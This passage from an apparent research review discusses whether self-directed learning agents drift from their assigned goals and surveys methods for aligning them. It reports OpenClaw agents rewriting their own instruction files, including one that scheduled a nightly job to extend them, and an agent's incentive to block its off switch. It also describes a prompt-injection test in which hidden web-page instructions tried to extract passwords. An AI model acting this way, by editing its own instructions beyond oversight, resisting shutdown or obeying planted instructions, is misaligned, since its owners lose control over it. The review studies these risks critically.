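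This matches the proposed feedback loop, but "collusion" is a misleading name for what the agents did, which most people would call cooperation. In the sample prompt, it means investing in a shared pool. If enough agents invest, everyone's money grows by 20%, whether or not they invested. The experiment shows that agents can abandon a trained habit when they see evidence that another behavior earns more, which would be worrying if the habit protected someone.

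A third experiment shows that the effects of training can also last. Agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. The original model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their roles, while agents trained to keep to their roles continued to do so. In all three experiments the models' weights stayed fixed after the initial training, so deleting the history would remove the history's influence.

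### The "uh-oh moment"

Absolute Zero reports that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, while inventing a problem, wrote that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and took it as a reason to work on safer training.

The passage shows that a model can produce such text during this kind of training, but it is weak evidence about the model's goals. Absolute Zero rewards a model for proposing problems that are hard to solve, so wanting to outsmart whoever tries them is close to what the model is trained to do. The reward does not explain the contempt for humans, but the model could have picked up the phrase from boastful puzzles or science fiction in its training text. To find evidence of drift, researchers would need to count such passages before and after training, do the same for a model trained on human-written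 problems, and check whether the passages predict the model's behavior.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Reports about agents in everyday use raise the same problem on a larger scale. OpenClaw agents can run commands, edit files and browse the web on a person's behalf. A file called SOUL.md holds their basic instructions, and an agent with permission can rewrite it. In the clearest reported example of possible drift, an agent set up a nightly job to add to its own instructions. Sheth and colleagues relay this story from another account. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) similarly cites Shambaugh for cases of personality drift and hostile behaviour in agents that could edit SOUL.md.

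An accurate anecdote can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or whether the agent or its owner started it. The origin of a change is especially hard to determine with OpenClaw because, as Sheth and colleagues note, users can install "Self-Evolve" add-ons that let an agent change its instructions without asking. Dated copies of those instructions and a record of the owner's requests would help answer this question.

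Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, provides many more cases but no clean comparison. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) explains that people can't post there directly but can post through their AI assistants. A strange post may therefore be what the agent's owner asked for. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites findings that agents drift away from their assigned roles and towards the kinds of post that attract votes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the content of individual agents' posts changed only modestly and in no common direction, and that the most active agents changed least. Neither result shows a change in values, since an agent can change what it posts without changing what it is willing to do.

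*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes a stronger claim, arguing mathematically that safety must decline in a closed society of self-evolving agents that receives no correction from outside. Moltbook is not closed in this sense, because owners can edit their agents' instructions and tell them what to post.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports a controlled experiment in which drift made attacks less successful. OpenClaw agents used Moltbook for 48 hours and could change their own instructions. Four models were then tested with one agent's instruction file, in its original and rewritten versions, on 30 web pages with hidden instructions, such as to hand over passwords or other private data. With the original file, the attacks succeeded 1, 7, 11 and 16 times, depending on the model. With the rewritten file, they succeeded 0, 4, 10 and 10 times.

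The researchers think the agents became more cautious because so many posts on Moltbook were about security, including 34 of the 100 most popular. Agents that started with stricter safety instructions also made fewer changes to them. The result comes from a single rewritten file and covers only one kind of attack, but it shows that an agent can change its own instructions without becoming less safe. Whether the changes make it more or less safe may depend on what it has been reading.

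### A long run with an intrinsic reward

None of these experiments was a long-term study of an agent with an explicit reward for novelty, learning progress or empowerment. Absolute Zero comes closest, because its reward for proposing a problem depends on the model's own success rate. But the model can propose only programming problems, and the published safety curve covers 200 training steps.

A direct test could use two copies of the robot. For a year, one would choose its goals by learning progress and could invent new ones, while the other would practise goals from its owner's list. Both would also choose goals freely for a week before that year and a week after it. People would then judge these goals without knowing which robot had chosen them, or when. If the first robot's goals became less acceptable and the second's did not, that would be evidence that choosing its own goals had led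 to drift.

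## Ways of aligning self-generated goals

The surest way to keep a robot's goals acceptable is to write them all in advance, but then the robot no longer chooses them. Most proposals leave it some choice and instead constrain, for example, the purpose its goals must serve or the way it explores. How a proposal can fail depends largely on what it constrains. For instance, a rule about which goals the robot may adopt doesn't prevent it from doing damage while pursuing a permitted one.

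### Purposes

Baldassarre and colleagues, whose paper now has the title *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*, want robots to explore freely, but in directions that serve their designers and users. Their framework has three levels:

- A purpose is what a person wants from the robot, such as fruit sorted into different containers.
- A desire is the robot's internal version of a purpose. It does not depend on any particular place.
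- A goal is a concrete situation that satisfies the desire in one place. In one kitchen it might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

Some desires are needs, such as keeping the battery charged, which the designer builds in. Others are missions, which the robot acquires during use, for example from instructions or demonstrations. The robot can also create its own missions to support the desires it already has. For example, it might learn to open doors to reach the fruit.

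A mission depends on a translation, f, from the robot's description of a situation to the person's:

mission = all situations m for which f(m) belongs to the person's purpose

The robot is aligned in a given place if the same states of the world there satisfy both its goal and the person's. Suppose the robot has misread the purpose and sorts fruit by colour. In a kitchen with only bananas and oranges, it does what its owner wants, so a test there would not reveal the mistake. But in a kitchen with red apples, green apples and strawberries, it puts the red apples with the strawberries.

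Baldassarre and colleagues call getting the desire right the alignment problem. A designer can build the desire into the robot, but may describe it wrongly. A user can explain it in words, but words are often ambiguous. The robot can infer it from examples, but this takes the user's time, and a few examples may fit several purposes, as the bananas and oranges do.

A robot with a correct desire still has to find the goals that satisfy it in a new place, which is the grounding problem. It has to recognise the objects around it, work out which ones matter, and generate arrangements that would count as success. A robot that fully understood the purpose might still put the pears in a glass cabinet, because the cabinet is also a container.

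The framework allows open-ended learning because some users want more than one result. A robot can sort three kinds of fruit into three containers, one kind in each, in six ways. Mastering two of these arrangements is enough for an owner who just wants the fruit sorted, but an owner who plans to name the arrangement later needs the robot to master all six. For the second owner, Baldassarre and colleagues score the robot by its average competence over every situation that satisfies the purpose, so a robot that has mastered two arrangements scores 2/6, or 0.33. The robot can then choose what to practise, as long as it stays within the purpose.

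A robot with several desires also has to weigh them against each other. One option is a weighted sum:

total utility = sum over desires of (priority × utility)

Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a robot with a need to recharge, with priority 2, and a mission to be near a smiling person during the day, with priority 10. By day, the robot keeps visiting the person and risks running out of power. At night, it sometimes disturbs someone who is asleep. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and assigns a negative utility to approaching people at night. After these changes, the robot behaves well.

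Watching a robot and correcting it afterwards works if it has disturbed someone's sleep, but not if it has broken a cabinet. Choosing actions by a weighted sum of the robot's needs can also let it break the cabinet. Suppose the robot has a need to learn, with priority 10, and a need to avoid damage, with priority 2. If breaking the cabinet has a utility of 0.3 for learning and −1 for damage, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot breaks it. Baldassarre and colleagues also allow a strict hierarchy, in which the robot must satisfy its safety needs before it considers anything else. This would protect the cabinet, but if the slightest risk of damage counted, the robot could never dust near it.

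### From a request to a drive

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, built a system that turns a person's request into missions for a robot. It uses language models in three stages:

1. A model restates the request and asks questions until the user confirms the restatement.
2. A model breaks the agreed purpose into missions, each of which is a situation for the robot to bring about, and gives each one a weight.
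3. A model writes a drive for each mission. This is a formula that equals zero when the robot has fulfilled the mission and grows as the robot gets further from fulfilling it.

For example, if a red apple belongs on the right side of a table, where its position x is above 0.5, the formula is

drive = max(0, 0.5 − x)

At x = 0.2, the drive is 0.3, and it falls to zero as the robot moves the apple to the right. The robot still has to learn which actions reduce its drives.

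The researchers wrote 45 vague requests for three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders by size. They compared the system's restatements with their own detailed descriptions, scoring similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Dialogue with a user made the scores high and stable for all three tasks. Showing the system a picture of the intended result was a poor substitute for dialogue, but it shortened the dialogue from an average of 4.5 rounds to 3.

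Harder tasks still caused trouble in the third stage. For stacking, an expert judged the drives invalid in 6 of 15 cases, usually because the agreed description was still ambiguous. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that an ambiguous description often produced different drives each time they ran the system. They suggest asking the user more questions when the drives differ, which would catch some misunderstandings before the robot acts, with little extra effort.

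They also tested the whole system in simulation and on a physical robot. The robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials, the robot consistently succeeded within three or four steps, close to the fewest possible.

The experiments show that dialogue can help a robot carry out a harmless request, but they don't test whether it avoids harm along the way. The drive for the red apple is zero once the apple is on the right, even if the robot knocked over a glass to get it there. To protect the glass, the designer would have to build in a separate need.

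### Built-in values

An agent can also derive its goals from general values, without waiting for a request. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built an agent of this kind, called ValuePlanner, for a simulated home. They started from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts human values into ten categories, and adapted it to seven: bodily security, secure surroundings, hedonism, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after one's surroundings) and enrichment (making everyday activities more meaningful). The agent tries to maximise

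total value gain = sum over steps and values of (weight × gain in that value)

A language model proposes a series of sub-goals, then criticises and revises the plan to increase the expected gain. A conventional planning program works out the actions for each sub-goal. The agent put leisure first when given the weights of a "Hedonist" and cleaned when given those of a "Steward".

In ten scenarios, ValuePlanner's average value gain was 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other agents. This result is partly circular, because a language model scored the gains using the same seven definitions that the agent was trying to satisfy. As a check, 13 people compared pairs of runs, and their judgements largely agreed with the scores. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model infer each agent's priorities from its behaviour, and compared these with the priorities it had been assigned. ValuePlanner's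 behaviour reflected its assigned priorities about as clearly as the other agents' behaviour reflected theirs, with a score of 0.80 against a range of 0.75 to 0.81.

The researchers chose the weights themselves to create varied characters, not to match an owner's values, so a Hedonist robot that plays while its owner's house is a mess is working as designed. The right weights cannot be derived from Schwartz's theory either, because it describes what people value, not what a robot should do.

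Even if the owner set the weights, other people might be unprotected. Zhang and colleagues left out power, tradition and universalism, which includes care for people in general. They also merged care for others into stewardship, because nobody else lives in the simulated home. None of the seven values clearly covers privacy. Suppose that reading a guest's letters raises stimulation by 5. If it lowers no other value, any positive weight on stimulation favours reading them, so somebody has to decide that the guest's privacy matters before any choice of weights can protect it. If reading them also lowers stewardship by 3, an agent with weights of 0.8 on stimulation and 0.2 on stewardship gets a total of 3.4 and reads the letters. With the weights reversed, the total is −1.4 and the agent doesn't read them.

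ValuePlanner's weights also never change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* argues that a truly intelligent system should be able to recognise when the world has changed and its values and goals should change too. For example, when a baby arrives in the house, a robot should probably care more about quiet and less about stimulation. But an agent that can revise its own weights can also drift, so someone would need to approve the revisions.

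### Screening proposed goals

Another possibility is to let an agent propose any goal and screen its goals before it acts. OMNI already uses a language model to pick out tasks that people would find interesting. The potion game showed that a model's own choices are a poor stand-in for people's, but even a perfect model of human interest would be the wrong filter for safety, because people are also interested in things that can cause harm, such as lock-picking, explosions and other people's letters. A robot that had mastered the puzzle box could next try to open the neighbours' front door, because that task is learnable and more interesting.

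The screen therefore has to check separately whether anyone affected would object. A language model could often judge this from general knowledge, since most people object to burglary, but in cases like the desk drawer it would have to ask the owner.

When an agent invents many goals, even an accurate screen will make many mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 goals, of which 1% are unacceptable, and the screen judges both acceptable and unacceptable goals correctly 95% of the time. It will let through five unacceptable goals and reject 495 harmless ones. Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm those five could do. Wasting potatoes would do little, but leaving the gas on to see what happens could be dangerous.

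The screen checks only a description of the goal, but much of the harm may come from how the agent pursues it. "Dust the shelves" would pass, although a careless robot could break the cabinet while dusting. If the program that generates goals learns from which ones pass, it could also get better at describing goals acceptably without getting better at choosing them.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

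Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually acting optimally will also try dangerous things. They propose instead an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. When there is enough to learn, it hands over control and observes what the mentor does and what happens.

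To decide when to hand over, Mentee estimates V, the amount it would learn about the world and the mentor's habits if the mentor acted for m steps. It then calculates

probability of handing over = sum over m and k of [1/(m²(m + 1))] × min(1, ηV/m)

The constant η sets how readily the agent asks for help. For each m, the sum includes the current estimate of V (k = 0) and the estimates from up to m − 1 steps ago. Including the earlier estimates makes the agent more likely to let the mentor finish what they started. The fractions in square brackets add up to 1, and the fraction for a single step (m = 1) is 1/2. If η is 0.1 and the robot expects to learn 2 bits from one step by the mentor, the m = 1 term adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 to the probability that it asks for help.

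Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of handing over falls to zero and its value eventually at least matches what the mentor would achieve from the same position. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount for it to learn.
2. If its probability of handing over kept returning to some fixed level, it would go on learning without limit, which is impossible.
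3. The probability must therefore fall to zero, which means that the mentor has almost nothing left to teach it.
4. By then, Mentee can accurately predict the reward from acting as the mentor would. If its own plan were bringing in less, it would notice and change the plan.

The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities the agent considers, and that the agent gives little weight to the distant future.

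The researchers tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid containing rewards and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. An agent can thus benefit from a mentor who knows what to avoid but doesn't know how to do the task well.

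The method requires a trustworthy mentor who has time to help, and it guarantees reward but not safety. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself when it isn't exploring if it generalises badly from what it has seen. A robot that has watched its owner dust wooden shelves might dust the glass cabinet just as hard. Mentee's reward also comes from outside the agent, so the method would make the robot's exploration safer but would not improve its goals.

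The robot also discovers less, because it may never find out what is inside a puzzle box that its mentor never opens. A person could instead let the robot explore and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the person can reliably recognise danger. They doubt that people always can, since someone may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because they would never think of it.

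### Empowering people instead

An agent that maximises its own empowerment may have a reason to block its off switch. Rewarding it for a person's empowerment instead reverses the incentive. Suppose the owner can choose from the same 16 combinations of lamp, tools and cabinet as the robot could, which gives the owner 4 bits of empowerment. Being able to switch the robot off doubles the number of combinations and raises the owner's empowerment to 5 bits, so a robot that blocked the switch would lose 1 bit of reward. The robot would not need to know what the owner wanted, because having more options is useful for many different aims.

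However, having more options does not always make a person better off. Breaking the cabinet reduces the owner's options by 1 bit. If the robot used the pieces to make 12 more tools, the owner would have 16 tools instead of 4, a gain of 2 bits. The robot would receive a net reward of 1 bit, even though the owner loved the cabinet and nobody wanted the new tools.

People sometimes want fewer options, too. Someone who is trying to stop smoking may ask the robot to throw away their cigarettes, and a reward for keeping the person's options open would discourage it from doing so. Giving one person more options can also harm someone else. For example, a guest has less privacy if the owner has a key to the guest room. Rewarding the robot for everyone's empowerment would require deciding how much each person's options count, which is again the problem of setting weights.

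### Training in values

Developers can also try to train a language model to have good values and rely on it to apply them to goals that nobody foresaw. This works only if the training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that machine-learning systems can fail unexpectedly when a situation differs even slightly from those in their training. A model's values may therefore not extend to every goal it invents.

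Self-generated goals may be especially hard to align. A model trained on written dilemmas is given the moral question, but an agent choosing what to practise has to notice that there is one. A robot that has been practising opening catches may treat a desk drawer as another catch, without considering whether it should open it. Later training can also weaken the effects of earlier training. Models that practised on harmless programming problems they had set themselves became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Developers would need to keep testing a model's values while it trains on its own goals, as well as before it starts.

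### Accepting some misalignment

All these methods leave some risk, and van Lier and colleagues argue that any method will. They point to the problems of choosing a set of values and programming it into a robot. A robot that reasons morally for itself might need something like consciousness, and could still arrive at values that people don't share. Van Lier and colleagues therefore want designers to stop aiming for the greatest possible alignment and ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable.

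They compare the problem to designing a playground. Children will fall however well somebody builds it, but the designer can limit the height of the equipment and put soft ground underneath. European law already uses a similar idea. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge that the risk remaining after their precautions is acceptable, but does not fully determine how to judge it. Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions:

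- The risk is limited. This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and also on whether people can undo it, how many people it could affect and whether small harms could add up.
- The risk is justified. Even a small risk may be unfair if it falls on people who had no say in accepting it, such as a guest whose belongings the owner's robot might break.
- The assessment is modifiable. Playground equipment that was once safe has burned children as summers have become hotter, so people must be able to revise an earlier judgement.

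To meet these conditions, they propose introducing robots in four stages:

1. Developers make the robot reliable and its appearance honest. They remove features that suggest abilities it lacks, such as eyes that cannot see.
2. A group of experts lists what could go wrong in a particular setting. The group can approve the robot, reject it, require changes to the setting or send it back to the developers.
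3. An organisation such as a museum or hospital introduces the robot gradually, under supervision, and phases out unwanted behaviour. This produces an "authorized envelope" of behaviours that the robot may learn.
4. People can then use the robot at home, within that envelope. Van Lier and colleagues suggest rules like those for pets, with licences for some robots and the removal of dangerous ones.

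The comparison with animals also explains why they think people could live with imperfect robots. People don't expect a dog to share human values, but they can anticipate most of the trouble it might cause because its body, past and surroundings limit what it can do. The comparison is less reassuring for a machine that keeps learning new skills, especially if thousands of copies receive the same update.

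Their argument for changing the aim depends on this chain of reasoning:

1. Full alignment is impossible.
2. Some misalignment will therefore remain, whatever designers do.
3. Even a closely aligned robot may do something unacceptable.
4. Maximising alignment is therefore not enough.
5. Designers should therefore aim for acceptable misalignment instead.

The first step of the argument is stronger for a general-purpose robot than for one with a narrow purpose. People will never agree on everything a household robot should value, but a robot could fully match its owner's wishes on something as narrow as where the fruit goes. The argument requires only that designers are unlikely to achieve full alignment in practice, not that it is strictly impossible.

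The third step is sound, as an example shows. Suppose one robot departs from its owner's wishes in 1% of tasks and does $1,000 of damage each time, while another departs in 5% of tasks and does $10 of damage each time. The first is more closely aligned, measured by how often it departs, but it does an average of $10 of damage per task, compared with $0.50 for the second. If closeness meant low expected harm, the second robot would be better aligned, and much of the conflict between alignment and acceptability would disappear.

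The last step does not follow from the others. Designers need a further standard because alignment isn't enough, but that is no reason to stop improving alignment. No bridge is perfectly safe, yet engineers keep making bridges safer while also deciding which ones to open. Van Lier and colleagues require designers to reduce risk as far as reasonably possible, which restores much of the aim of improving alignment. Their three conditions are most useful for deciding whether to release a robot, and they also address who bears the risk, which a measure of alignment would miss.

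The stages also depend on the kind of technical control that alignment research is trying to provide. Before a robot can go into homes, it needs a mechanism that keeps its learning inside the authorised envelope, and van Lier and colleagues do not explain how to build one. The organisation that defines the envelope can judge only the behaviour it has seen. If the robot later learns to use a tool as a lever, somebody has to decide, preferably before the robot acts, whether this is a new behaviour or a permitted use of a tool. Van Lier and colleagues also do not specify who would oversee the stages, or how the framework would apply to agents built on language models, which often have no body to limit what they can do.
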